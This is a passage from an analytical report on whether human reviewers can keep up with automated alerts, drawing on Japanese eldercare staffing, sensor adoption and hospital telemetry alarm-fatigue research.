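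Recruitment on the scale the ministry hopes for would do little to slow the ratio's fall. If the care workforce grew by 1.5% a year, the ratio would still fall by almost 13% a year. Even if the workforce grew by 6% a year, as it did from 2000 to 2023, the ratio would fall by about 9% a year. Japan has good reasons to recruit care workers, above all that older people need care, but recruitment can't stop the ratio from falling.

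Governments have more influence over deployment than over birth rates. One Japanese subsidy programme now covers up to four-fifths of what care providers spend on technology. Providers can also respond quickly to incentives. In May 2025, only 5.3% of them used Japan's electronic system for exchanging care plans. The government then waived the fee and made membership a condition for certain payments, and by July 2026 the share was 53.1%, according to 厚生労働省's *介護現場の生産性向上等の推進* (2026). No training programme could increase a workforce tenfold in those 14 months. However, the system mostly replaces fax and post, so it adds few decisions for anyone to check.

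### What the adoption figures leave out

Nobody publishes the number of alerts, so the share of facilities with monitoring devices is a rough substitute. It counts a facility with sensors on two beds the same as one with sensors on a hundred. The ministry pays a larger bonus to facilities that meet certain conditions, including having devices in every room, so the number of devices per facility is probably rising, which would make the 16% figure too low.

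Other weaknesses could make the growth estimate too high. Only 35.1% of the care providers that received the 2025 survey answered it, and those with new technology may have been more willing to reply. The growth also can't continue in this form, because at 16% a year the share of facilities with the technology would reach 100% in about five years. After that, alerts could increase only if facilities added devices or the devices sent more alerts.

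The comparison also mixes groups of workers. The 2.126 million workers include home helpers, but only 3.1% of home-visit services have monitoring devices. In October 2024, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare counted 299,123 care staff in nursing homes and 124,137 in health facilities for older people. Changes in staffing at residential facilities alone would be a better basis for the calculation.

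The workforce would be the bigger cause only if alerts had grown by no more than about 4% in three years. The share of facilities with devices grew by 57%, so the average equipped facility would have to send about a third fewer alerts than before. A drop that large is conceivable, since alerts from heart monitors in the Scottish hospitals described earlier fell by 41% in a year, partly because of a software filter. A care home that removed false alarms as successfully could add sensors for several years without adding work. But this would be a deliberate effort to reduce the number of decisions, so it supports the view that deployment is where the ratio can be changed.

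### Where the workforce could be the larger cause

Once a system is fully installed, the number of decisions may stop growing. If a care home already has sensors in every room and loses one of its five night workers, the number of reviewers per alert falls by a fifth, entirely because of staffing. This is most likely to happen in regions that are losing people. In Akita, in the north-east, 40.0% of residents are 65 or older, compared with 22.8% in Tokyo, according to Japan Today's *Japan elderly population hits fresh high at 29.4%*, a report on the 2025 census. Recruiting is hard everywhere in Japan, with 4.02 care jobs for every applicant nationally in September 2025, but the ministry's committee found that the figure ranged from about two to more than eight depending on the prefecture.

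Small groups of specialists are also vulnerable. If three doctors in a region can check a certain kind of scan and one retires, the ratio falls by a third at once. Deployment would have to grow by half to have the same effect. National averages hide such losses because they include surplus specialists in Tokyo, who can't help a hospital in Akita unless they can work remotely and hold the right licence.

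Home care is a less clear case. It had 14.14 jobs per applicant in fiscal 2023, and The Japan News reports that the number of home helpers fell by 8,500 that year to about 500,000. Co-op Aichi, a consumer cooperative in Nagoya, could send staff only half as often as clients wanted. But the shortage is reducing care itself more than oversight of automation, because home care still has few monitoring devices. If providers respond by installing sensors in people's homes, they will add alerts in the part of the sector with the fewest people to answer them.

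### Whether AI frees people to become reviewers

An optimist could reply that deployment supplies its own reviewers. If software does work that people used to do, those people have time to check it. The calculation is simple:

> Hours freed = decisions × (time to decide by hand − review time)

Suppose a benefits office makes 1,000 decisions a day, and each used to take a caseworker 20 minutes, for a total of 333 hours. If software now drafts the decisions and a proper review takes three minutes, the office needs only 50 hours a day, which frees 283. The caseworkers already know the rules, so they can review without long retraining. The same staff could handle 6.7 times as many decisions before running out of hours. At 16% growth a year, the office would take more than 12 years to reach that volume.

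The reply is right about offices like this one, as long as the employer keeps the caseworkers. If it buys the software to cut staff, the freed hours are lost too. The caseworkers also have to stay good at a task they no longer do themselves, and clinicians may lose skill in that situation.

The software company is a useful test because its engineers could already review code. AI helped them write more code, and more of them became reviewers. But there still weren't enough new reviewers, because the number of changes grew about four times as much as the number of reviewers. The time AI saves can go into producing more output, which the company had set as a target.

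Monitoring systems are harder for the optimist because their alerts don't always replace checks that a person would have made. Nobody used to check every bed every minute. Still, in tests at 38 facilities, sensors cut the time that each night worker spent on direct care and rounds by an average of 17 minutes, according to the slides on care technology. That is enough for five or six three-minute checks. But it takes the savings of 28 night workers to make up one eight-hour shift, and those workers are in different buildings, so a manager can't combine the savings to replace a worker.

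The ministry says in its later slides that providers should use the saved time for direct care, less overtime, more holidays and staff training. These are sensible aims, and the training could improve oversight too. But an hour spent bathing a resident can't be spent checking alerts, so the same saving can't count as both better care and more oversight capacity.

Japan does not appear to have many people waiting for new work. Across all occupations there were 1.10 jobs per applicant in September 2025, slightly down from 1.17 in fiscal 2023. AI may be freeing people in particular offices or occupations, which a national average wouldn't reveal. If so, few of them had moved into care by fiscal 2024, when the care workforce grew by 487.

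Training slows such moves. The standard college course for a certified care worker, Japan's national qualification in the field, takes at least two years and 1,850 hours. People who qualify through work experience need a course of at least six months and 450 hours. An office worker whose job disappears this year could qualify through college in about two years, but by then the number of alerts would have risen by about a third at 16% annual growth. Employers could train people much sooner for simple checks that don't need this qualification, but the cases that software passes to a person are often difficult.

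People who hold a licence are a more promising source. Yokota (2026), in *695,000 Licensed Nurses Not at Work*, counts 695,461 licensed nurses in Japan who are not practising, even though there are 2.20 nursing jobs per applicant. If one in twenty returned to review alerts or records, that would be about 35,000 people. Some might prefer part-time work at a screen to a hospital ward. But many left for reasons that a new job title won't remove. Yokota blames low pay, among other things, and reports that mental illness is cited in 52.5% of resignations among new graduates. Reviewing a constant stream of alerts could also be stressful.

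Japan doesn't know how large its reserve of certified care workers is. Those who leave the profession are supposed to register with their prefecture, but only about 56,000 people were on the register in September 2025, and the committee concluded that the system wasn't working well enough.

### Older workers and migrants

Older people already do a good deal of care work. Staff aged 65 or over make up 7.6% of care workers in facilities and 14.5% in home care. The president of a home-care company in Tokyo told The Japan News that people in their seventies and eighties, who will soon retire, are supporting the elderly now. Yuki describes an older helper who hurt her back and had to stop working. The agency couldn't find a replacement for her 89-year-old client, so the client's daughter and son-in-law, who run their own business half an hour's drive away, now take turns helping three days a week.

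Oversight could suit some of these workers better than lifting and bathing people. A care worker with a bad back can still judge whether an alert looks serious and tell a colleague which room to go to. This adds capacity only if a colleague is available to go. Even then, it only delays the problem, because a worker who retires at 73 instead of 68 leaves the same gap five years later.

A shortage of care workers can also reduce the number of reviewers in other fields, because some people leave their jobs to look after relatives. About 106,000 people in Japan did so in 2022, and half of them were in their forties and fifties. When a radiologist or an experienced caseworker resigns to care for her mother, her employer loses years of expertise.

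Migration to Japan has grown much faster than the domestic workforce. The number of foreign residents rose by 39.8% between 2020 and 2025, to 3.84 million, while the total population fell by 2.5%. By June 2025, six years after the Specified Skilled Worker visa was introduced, 54,916 people were working in care under it, equivalent to about 2.6% of the care workforce. Since April 2025 they may also work in home care under certain conditions. Unlike offshore reviewers, they can cover night shifts in person.

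More than half of the new students at Japan's care colleges, 4,532 of 7,970, now come from abroad. Over 90% of Japanese students pass the national examination, compared with 30 to 40% of international students, and international students with better Japanese are more likely to pass. Language matters for oversight because a reviewer has to read a resident's records and explain to a doctor why an alert is worrying. Under a temporary rule, college graduates can hold the qualification for five years without passing the examination. The rule is due to end with the graduates of fiscal 2026, and the committee could not agree whether to extend it. An extension would increase the number of certified workers, but not necessarily the number who can do a demanding check.

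Recruitment of foreign care workers is also small compared with the need. Shiga's centre for foreign care workers helped 146 people into jobs between fiscal 2020 and 2024, while the prefecture expects to be short of 9,000 care workers by 2040. Nationally, the Specified Skilled Worker visa has added an average of almost 9,000 care workers a year, or about 0.4% of the care workforce. Five times as many would add about 2% a year, which would more than offset the workforce's decline in 2023 but would be far below the growth in monitoring devices.

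## Hospital alarms and the limits of one person's attention

If each care worker has more alerts to answer every year, she may start to miss some. Hospitals have had this problem for decades. Their cardiac telemetry systems send patients' heart rhythms to a central screen. Software raises an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit, and a person decides whether someone needs to check on the patient. That person is a human on the loop, as in a care home with sensors. Researchers have counted the alarms and timed the responses.

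### From the sensor to the bedside

*What Happened on Telemetry?* (Sandau and Funk, 2019) describes a hospital where technicians watched the monitors from another part of the building. One of them saw that a 78-year-old woman's heart was slowing and phoned her ward. Her nurse was busy with another patient, so the ward put him on hold, and while he waited the woman's heart stopped. He phoned again and nobody answered. He wondered whether staff were already with her or whether the reading was wrong. The nurse found her when making the morning check of vital signs, and resuscitation failed.

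The technician noticed the emergency several minutes before the nurse did. This delay occurred on the phone, but delays can occur at any step between the sensor and the bed.

| Step | What should happen | What causes delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and software | The monitor detects an abnormal rhythm and raises an alarm | Loose electrodes, or a built-in wait before the alarm sounds |
| Technician | A person at the screen judges whether the alarm is real | Too many patients, or another alarm at the same moment |
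| Phone call | The technician tells the patient's nurse | The nurse is busy or doesn't answer |
| Nurse | The nurse goes to the bed and acts | Other patients, or doubt about whether the alarm is real |

These delays can combine. In a case from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, a patient's electrodes had come loose so often that staff assumed the latest abnormal reading came from another loose electrode. The technician phoned the nurse but couldn't reach her. He was supposed to try again after five minutes, but by then he was dealing with another patient's heart rhythm and forgot. Meanwhile, the first patient had developed a dangerous rhythm.

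The human steps take time even when nobody forgets anything. *In hospital cardiac arrest* reports 18 mock emergencies in monitored units. Staff took an average of 76 seconds to respond to a simulated cardiac arrest and 169 seconds to deliver a shock, while an automatic defibrillator responded in 8 seconds and delivered a shock in 38. The staff's response times also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to how quickly they would respond to any one patient.

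### How many alarms a nurse gets

Intensive care produces the most alarms. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research that counted 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, or about 40 an hour. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* cites a similar figure of 45.5 an hour. A 2011 count in AAMI's *Alarms Research* was only 96 per patient per day, and half the patients had 34 or fewer. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because some include every device at the bedside and others only the heart monitor.

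At 40 alarms an hour per patient, a nurse with two patients would get one every 45 seconds, or 960 over a twelve-hour shift. Spending ten seconds on each would take more than two and a half hours. Many alarms stop before anyone could reach the bed. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*.

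Most alarms need no action. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review, puts the share at 72% to 99% in earlier studies and up to 94% in recent ones. Some of these alarms are accurate. If a patient's oxygen level dips for a few seconds and recovers, the alarm is correct but the nurse has nothing to do. This is why 71% of alarms could be classed as valid in the research behind the count of 950 to 987, even though so few lead to treatment.

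The most detailed record is 551 hours of video, filmed in 2014 and 2015, of 38 nurses caring for 100 children. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms, or about one in 235, were actionable. The nurses took an average of 10.4 minutes to respond, but a quicker response would rarely have changed anything.

### Why a good detector still gives mostly false alarms

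Poor equipment accounts for some of the false alarms, but even an excellent detector would produce many of them, because emergencies are rare.

*Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* covers 72,199 orders for heart monitoring at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group. Each order lasted up to 72 hours. Staff called the emergency team in 2,677 cases, of which 1,326 were cardiac, so about 1.8% of orders involved a cardiac emergency.

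Suppose a hospital uses software to check 1,000 such patients once an hour for the full 72 hours. That makes 72,000 checks, 18 of which coincide with an emergency. If the software catches 99% of emergencies and gives a false alarm in only 1% of the other checks, it will detect practically all 18 emergencies but also raise about 720 false alarms, so only 2.4% of its alarms will be true.

The general formula is:

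> Share of alarms that are true = (event rate × detection rate) ÷ (event rate × detection rate + (1 − event rate) × false-alarm rate)

Here the event rate is 18 ÷ 72,000, or 0.025% per check. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more than raising the detection rate, since the detector already catches nearly every event.

| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms among 1,000 patients | Share of alarms that are true |
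|---|---|---|
| 1% | 720 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 72 | 20% |
| 0.025% | 18 | 50% |

For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could give only one false alarm in every 4,000 hours of monitoring. Checking more often makes that rate harder to achieve. If the software checked every minute and still erred on 1% of checks, it would raise about 43,000 false alarms.

The example counts only emergencies as true alarms, but other events, such as a slow deterioration, also deserve a nurse's attention, so a real ward would have a somewhat higher share of useful alarms. However, the event rate depends on who is monitored, and hospitals monitor many patients at low risk. In Cleveland, recovery from heart surgery was the most common reason for telemetry, accounting for a fifth of orders, but only 0.6% of those orders involved a cardiac emergency. With the same detector, less than 1% of those patients' alarms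 would be true.

### What rare events and false alarms do to attention

Psychologists studied this kind of work long before hospitals installed central monitors. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a shift. He had people stare for two hours at a clock hand that moved one small step each second and occasionally jumped two. They missed about one in six of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about one in four in the second. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

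People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They had learned to expect no tool and stopped looking too soon.

People respond less to alarms that are usually false. James Bliss and colleagues tested this in 1995 with students who had to answer alarms while doing another task on a computer. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so those who heard mostly false alarms answered few of them. This is the laboratory version of alarm fatigue, in which staff exposed to many alarms that need no action respond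 more slowly or not at all.

Hospital staff might do better than students and clock-watchers because they have patients to worry about. The filmed nurses did in one respect, because they responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. But *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a summary by the Philadelphia children's hospital that ran the study (CHOP), also reports that responses got a little slower with each hour of a shift. Nurses with less than a year of experience were faster than their colleagues, as were nurses with only one patient. The newer nurses had perhaps not yet learned how often alarms are false, though they may also have been more anxious or had easier assignments.

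Monitor technicians in a recent experiment performed poorly from the start, but they didn't get worse over time. In *Virtual Monitoring Technician Performance in High-Fidelity Simulations of Remote Patient Monitoring*, Sanghavi, Peng and colleagues (2025) had 12 technicians watch 36 simulated patients for an hour. Only 52% of their responses were correct. They scored 0.48 on d′, a measure of how well someone can tell real signals from the rest, on which zero means pure guessing. They also tended not to respond unless they were fairly sure.

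The experiment doesn't refute Mackworth, because an hour is short compared with a hospital shift and twelve people are too few to reveal a modest decline. The technicians' ratings of their own workload rose from 38 to 64 out of 100 over the hour.

The technicians recognised urgent alerts, which came with a sound, in 9 seconds, but took 13 minutes to recognise advisory alerts, which only appeared on the screen. Adding a sound to every alert would make the urgent ones stand out less.

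### How many patients one person can watch

Hospitals differ widely in how many patients they have one person monitor. For *Use of monitor watchers in hospitals* (2016), Funk, Ruppel and colleagues surveyed 413 hospital staff in the United States, almost all of them nurses. Of these, 61% said their hospital employed monitor watchers, who watch the central screen and alert the nurses. Watchers had 29 patients each on average. The maximum per watcher averaged 38 across hospitals and ranged from 8 to 100. Of the respondents who knew whether their hospital had ever analysed the effect of using watchers, three-quarters said it had not.

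*Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (Segall, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015) tested how the number of patients one person monitors affects how quickly they respond to dangerous heart rhythms. According to the grant summary from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, hospitals had been setting patient loads by what the technology allowed rather than by human limits.

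The researchers recruited 42 telemetry technicians and cardiac nurses and randomly assigned each to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. The screens showed heart recordings from real patients. As in their normal work, the participants documented events and phoned to report them. At some point one simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a form of cardiac arrest in which the heart quivers instead of pumping blood. The researchers measured how long each participant took to report it.

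Response times rose significantly as the number of patients increased. Participants with 48 patients missed the researchers' goal of responding in under 20 seconds significantly more often than any other group. Participants' handling of less critical events also worsened as the number of patients grew.

Later papers, including those by Funk and by Sandau, cite the trial as showing that watching more than 40 patients causes a significant delay. That is a fair summary, but treating 40 as a safe limit would be risky. Each group had only eight or nine people, and each person faced a single cardiac arrest, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between 16 patients and 40. The participants also knew they were in an experiment and watched for four hours, whereas most of the watchers in Funk's survey worked twelve-hour shifts, and 22% of respondents said watchers had clerical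 duties too.

Lowering each watcher's patient load may require fewer extra staff than managers expect. A hospital with 480 monitored patients needs ten watchers on duty at 48 patients each, and twelve at 40 each. At the earlier estimate of 5.2 employees per round-the-clock post, the hospital would have to employ about 62 people instead of 52. Halving the load from 48 to 24 would require 104, a much bigger commitment where workers are scarce.

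Delay also has causes other than the number of patients. For *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022) simulated cardiac emergencies in six working units in three hospitals, 62 to time the watchers and 128 to time the staff in the units. Responses were faster when the central screen was in the unit, and experience made no difference. Responses were slower when nurses felt busier, which adding watchers would not fix.

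Surprisingly, alarms reached a nurse faster when the watcher told an intermediary, who then told the nurse, than when the watcher contacted the nurse directly. Someone at the ward desk can probably answer the phone at once and see who is free, whereas a nurse may be in the middle of washing a patient. The units also differed in other ways, and the researchers say they could isolate each factor only to a limited extent.

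### Whether watchers help patients

The experiments measured response times to simulated arrests, and faster responses don't prove that watchers save lives. An older study, published in 1997, suggests that they may not. According to Relias Media's *Are Dedicated Monitor Watchers Necessary?*, a university hospital had a registered nurse watch the monitors of a 26-bed heart unit for nine months, while it treated 1,185 patients. For another nine months, with 1,198 patients, the unit had no watcher and the ward nurses handled the alarms themselves. The study found no difference in deaths, and Funk and colleagues note that most other adverse outcomes were no less common with a watcher.

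The study was too small to settle the question. If 1.8% of patients had a cardiac emergency, as in Cleveland, there would have been about 22 emergencies in each period. Even if the watcher had prevented half of them, the difference would have been hard to distinguish from chance. The unit also had only 26 beds, so the ward nurses were never far from a patient, and a watcher could add less than she would in a large building.

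Watchers can still spare nurses many interruptions. At one hospital they intercepted 87% of telemetry alerts before they reached a nurse, including 5,170 of the 6,954 that suggested a lethal rhythm. None of the 6,954 led to a call for the emergency team, so the watchers seem to have judged well. But because none of those alerts was a real cardiac arrest, the study couldn't show whether the watchers would have passed one on to a nurse. The team was called to seven patients during that time. Five weren't on telemetry, and the other two had low oxygen levels, which a different sensor detected.

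The largest test of central monitoring was at the Cleveland Clinic, which reports that its central unit monitored 99,048 patients between March 2014 and April 2015 and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units. That is about 17 a day for each unit, far fewer than the hundreds of alarms that a single intensive care patient can generate. *Off-site central monitoring of cardiac telemetry effective for non-critical patients* (Fisher and Milligan, 2016) reports that more than half of the notifications were unrelated to the patient's heart rhythm or circulation, and that most of these concerned failed leads.

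Each technician in the Cleveland unit watched up to 48 patients, the load at which participants in Segall's trial most often took too long. Even so, the unit gave accurate notice of 79% of the events that the researchers assessed, Cardiovascular Business reports. The results are compatible because the trial measured whether staff reported a cardiac arrest within 20 seconds, while the Cleveland figure measures whether technicians gave accurate notice. The Cleveland study had no control group, so nobody knows how many of these events ward nurses would have caught on their own or how the technicians would have done with 30 patients each.

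Besides moving the screens, Cleveland had required doctors to state a reason for putting a patient on telemetry, and the number of monitored patients outside intensive care fell by 15.5%. Lead technicians interpreted rhythms as they came in, and according to Sandau and Funk, the phone system held an up-to-date list of which nurse had which patient. There was a crisis phone for the most serious cases, and the technicians could alert the emergency team directly, which they did for 105 patients. The technician whose call went on hold had none of these alternatives when the nurse was busy.

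Watching therefore seems to help most when the watcher can judge an alarm and reach somebody who is free to act. Some hospitals no longer let watchers make that judgment. A nurse in Funk's survey wrote that her hospital had stopped allowing watchers to interpret rhythms, so they phoned about everything and passed the alarm fatigue on to her. Another nurse received about ten calls in a typical shift and repeatedly had to explain that the rhythm was harmless. Hospitals may make this rule so that an inexperienced watcher never dismisses a real emergency. In 87% of the remote monitoring rooms that respondents described, no nurse, doctor or other licensed person had to be present.

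Good watchers also have a drawback for nurses. One respondent found them helpful but "always felt a step behind" because she no longer checked alarms and rhythm strips herself. If the watcher is ill or the phone fails, the hospital has to rely on nurses who have stopped practising this skill.

### Fewer alarms, and what the filters miss

A hospital that can't hire more people can try to reduce the number of alarms, and sometimes a small change to the settings is enough. In 2011 research from AAMI, raising the upper limit for heart rate from 120 to 130 beats a minute removed more than half of the heart-rate alarms. But with the higher limit, the monitor no longer alerts staff to a patient whose heart rate stays at 125.

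Software can also wait before it sounds an alarm, in case the problem goes away. In the Kenyan unit, a wait of just over 30 seconds would have removed 87% of alarms. This is reasonable for a brief dip in oxygen but not for ventricular fibrillation, where Segall's team allowed only 20 seconds for the human response. Some systems wait much longer. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors, describes a system that sent an alert only after a reading had been abnormal for at least 14 minutes. It still produced 972 alerts, of which 878 concerned technical problems. Two reviewers judged only 33 of the other 94 to be true.

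Larger reductions are possible when software considers how severe a problem is as well as how long it lasts. *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* reports that patients sent a median of 74 alerts a day without filtering. Removing faulty readings reduced this only to 67, but adding clinical criteria cut it to 5. A nurse could plausibly follow up five alerts a day per patient, at least for a small group. However, the main result is a count of alerts, which doesn't show whether any of the discarded ones came from a patient who was getting worse.

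Artificial intelligence is meant to remove false alarms without losing true ones, but much of the evidence comes from stored data. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* simulated an alarm system based on a neural network that forecasts patients' readings. The system reduced the false-alarm rate by 38.4% compared with fixed limits and detected 84.6% of events. At those rates, it would cut the 720 false alarms in the earlier example to about 440 but miss about three of the 18 emergencies. Around 97% of its alarms would still be false. According to the paper, the simulation ignores how staff respond and how busy they are, and hospitals need a clinical test before they use such a system.

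The way researchers count alarms can make these systems look less demanding than they are. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* divides each patient's stay into eight-hour blocks and counts a block as one alarm if the risk score reaches the threshold at any point. This allows a fair comparison between prediction tools. But a score that crossed the threshold ten times within one block would still count as one alarm, even though the nurse would hear ten if the hospital's software didn't mute the repeats.

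Nurses can also reduce alarms themselves when reminded. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, nurses with a reminder tool paused alarms before procedures, switched off unnecessary ones and adjusted limits more often than a control group did. They also had fewer repeated alarms and responded faster, but only compared with their own earlier performance, not with the control group. Each adjustment takes a little of the nurse's time, and a switched-off alarm can't warn her if the patient's condition changes.

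A drop in alarms is therefore not enough to show that a filter works. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that a reduction doesn't help if important signals arrive late or if staff have to go back to watching patients by hand. A proper trial would have to count missed emergencies, and because emergencies are rare, it would need very many patients.

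Staff have good reason to be wary of new systems. All 14 intensive care workers interviewed for *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* brought up alarm fatigue. One estimated that 85% of alarms were false but said she was ethically obliged to check every one.

*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that, before anyone trains the software, the clinical team agree on an alert budget, the maximum number of alerts per day that staff can handle. In the paper's example, software scores each patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit six times a day, producing 120 scores. If 5% of them trigger an alert and one alert in five is useful, the nurses get six alerts a day, of which about five need no action. If the team will accept only two alerts a day, no more than 1.7% of scores may trigger one.

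A daily alert budget protects the nurses' attention, and a manager could adjust it to the number of people on duty. But it also limits how many patients the system can help. If three patients in the unit deteriorate on the same day, a system restricted to two alerts will miss at least one.

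## Sensors, robots and staffing rules in Japanese eldercare

Night workers in Japanese care homes traditionally make rounds, opening each door at set times to check the resident, whether or not anything is wrong. Where the beds have sensors, workers can wait for a signal that somebody is getting up and go only to that room. This saves walking and lets residents sleep. But a resident in trouble then gets help only if the sensor detects the problem and a worker is free to come.

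Japan has loosened its staffing rules for eldercare homes that use sensors and robots. The rules specify how many fewer staff these homes can have, and each home must test the lower staffing level before adopting it permanently.

### The devices in use

The table shows the share of residential facilities that had each kind of device in autumn 2025, according to a health ministry survey.

| Device | Share of facilities | What it does |
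|---|---|---|
| Record software | 56.4% | Stores the notes that staff enter on a phone or tablet |
| Bed and room sensors | 47.2% | Alert staff when a resident leaves the bed; some also show sleep, vital signs or a camera picture |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | Can let one worker bathe a resident who used to need two |
| Headsets and similar | 22.3% | Let a worker speak to all her colleagues at once |
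| Lifting aids | 15.8% | Take some of the weight when a resident moves from bed to wheelchair |

Most of these devices save effort on tasks that workers already do. Sensors matter more for oversight because they influence whether and when a worker looks at a resident. Headsets then let the worker reach everyone on the shift immediately, whereas the technician in the hospital case described earlier was on hold when a patient's heart stopped.

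Sensors cost about ¥250,000 each on average. Only 32.9% of the facilities with sensors had enough to monitor every resident individually. In 52.1%, the sensors covered only some residents, so the night worker may have to rely on alerts for those residents and make rounds to check on the others.

### One worker for every three residents

The basic staffing standard for the three main kinds of care home is at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents who need care, as the health ministry explained to the government's regulatory reform council in December 2025. These homes are special nursing homes, health facilities for older people and "specified facilities" (mostly private homes with care included).

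The standard counts full-time equivalents on the payroll, not people on duty at a given time. A home with 60 residents needs 20 full-time staff. At 40 hours a week each, they supply 800 hours, enough for an average of 4.8 people on duty around the clock, before holidays and sick leave. Most are needed during the day, so only two may be on duty at night.

Most homes employ more people than they have to. In 2023, special nursing homes averaged 2.0 residents per worker, health facilities 2.2 and specified facilities 2.6.

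### Where the 0.9 came from

The idea of an exception came from SOMPO Care, which runs private care homes. In December 2021 it proposed to the regulatory reform council that homes with advanced technology be allowed to employ fewer people if the quality of care held up. The Cabinet agreed in June 2022 to study the question, and the health ministry organised trials over two fiscal years.

A 2023 paper by the council's secretariat lists the results for 17 homes. The number of residents per worker rose from 2.49 to 2.88 in 12 homes run by one company, and from 2.73 to 2.86 in five homes run by three companies. Only six of the 17 homes ended up with more than three residents per worker, and the highest figure was 3.30.

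Besides sensors, SOMPO Care used bathing equipment that needed one worker instead of two, and beds that automatically turned residents, which staff had been doing by hand every two hours. Assistants took over chores such as serving meals and making beds. Because the trials tested the whole reorganisation at once, they cannot show how many staff the sensors alone would have saved.

The ministry set the new minimum at 0.9 workers per three residents, or one for every 3.33, and cited the trials' maximum of 3.3 residents per worker. A home may only reduce staffing to the level its own trial supports. If it managed with 3.2 residents per worker, it has to stay at 3.2 or run another trial. It would be reckless to base a national minimum on the best of 17 trial results if every home could use it straight away.

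### What a home has to prove

The exception has applied since 2024, and only to specified facilities. The health ministry's March 2024 notice requires a home to use a sensor in every room, headsets or a chat tool for all care staff on the same shift, and software that handles care records from entry to use. Residents or their families must consent to the sensor and can have it switched off. The home must also divide the work sensibly, for example by giving cleaning and meal preparation to assistants.

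It then tries out the lower staffing for at least three months. During this time it still has to meet the normal standard, so the surplus workers wait in the building without working. This protects residents if the smaller team can't cope. A committee that includes frontline care staff compares the results with those from before the trial, and the home can apply the exception only if:

- direct care takes up a larger share of working time, according to a five-day time study;
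- residents score no worse on the WHO-5, a five-question scale of wellbeing, or on a scale of daily living and cognition;
- total working hours and overtime have fallen;
- staff score no worse on an 18-question stress scale, and their motivation has not dropped.

The home sends the results to its licensing authority and repeats the measurements at least once a year. Its committee must meet at least every three months. The European rules on human oversight require much less evidence from an organisation that reduces its number of reviewers.

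None of the four tests measures how quickly staff respond to an alert or how many alerts they miss. The committee has to analyse accidents and near misses that the devices cause, but no set number of them makes a home fail. A home may also leave out a resident whose score fell for reasons clearly unrelated to the trial, which is fair to the home, but the home makes the first judgment about which reasons are unrelated.

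The time study's form lists "using and checking monitoring devices" as indirect work, along with cleaning and paperwork. A worker who studies the screen for longer before deciding whether to go to a room therefore lowers the share of direct care and makes it harder for the care home to pass the test. This gives managers a reason to limit the time workers spend on this part of oversight.

Once the exception applies, the surplus workers no longer wait in the building. Instead, the home needs a list of people who can get there in an emergency, generally within 30 minutes. That helps in a fire or an outbreak of illness, but is much too slow for a resident who has stopped breathing.

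### Few homes have used the exception

In November 2025, nine homes run by three companies were using the exception. By mid-January 2026, 27 were using it, out of more than 6,000 specified facilities. Among 479 facilities that had not applied, only 6.5% were considering it. When asked why, 39.0% said that using several kinds of device was difficult, and 38.2% said they did not intend to staff at the lower level.

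Money is part of the explanation. Since 2024, care homes with at least one kind of device have been able to claim a premium of 10 units (roughly ¥100) per resident per month, and those that use all three kinds and can show results get 100 units (roughly ¥1,000). In April 2026, 50.3% of special nursing homes claimed the lower premium and 4.3% the higher one. At a March meeting of the subcommittee that advises the ministry on care fees, the representative of the health facilities' association said that his own facility receives about ¥100,000 a month from the premium for some 100 beds, while its technology costs more than ¥300,000 a month to run (minutes in 厚生労働省, *第255回社会保障審議会介護給付費分科会*, 2026).

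### Less slack time in three homes

Slack time is working time in which staff are free to respond to something unexpected. The ministry's time-study form records it separately from breaks, so the Japanese trials are unusually useful for judging oversight capacity.

In fiscal 2024 the ministry studied three specified facilities that had been reorganising their work since the year before. Staff recorded their own time, 77 of them in the earlier year and 60 in the later one. Per eight hours of work, the results were:

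| Activity | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct care | 209.3 minutes | 232.3 minutes | +23.0 |
| Indirect work, excluding records and communication | 96.4 minutes | 91.6 minutes | −4.8 |
| Slack time | 36.6 minutes | 22.9 minutes | −13.7 |

The ministry presents the increase in direct care as a success, and for residents it may well be one. But the drop in workers' slack time was about 60% as large as that increase. During the later trial, the homes' average number of residents per worker also rose from 2.80 to 2.98, so each worker had less slack time and more residents who might suddenly need help.

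Suppose four workers are on duty and their free moments fall independently. If each has 36.6 minutes of slack time, there is a 27% chance that at least one is free when an alert comes. With 22.9 minutes each, the chance is 18%. Busy workers can interrupt some tasks, such as paperwork, but they can't leave a resident who is halfway out of the bath. When staff spend more of the shift on direct care, alerts more often reach people who can't safely walk away.

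A possible defense of the trials is that homes with sensors need less slack time because staff can see problems coming. This is plausible, but the published results don't include the before-and-after response times that would show whether it is true.

The rules set no minimum for slack time. A home must increase the share of time spent on direct care and can take those minutes from slack time, so it can pass the test by using up its reserve for emergencies.

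### What the time studies cannot show

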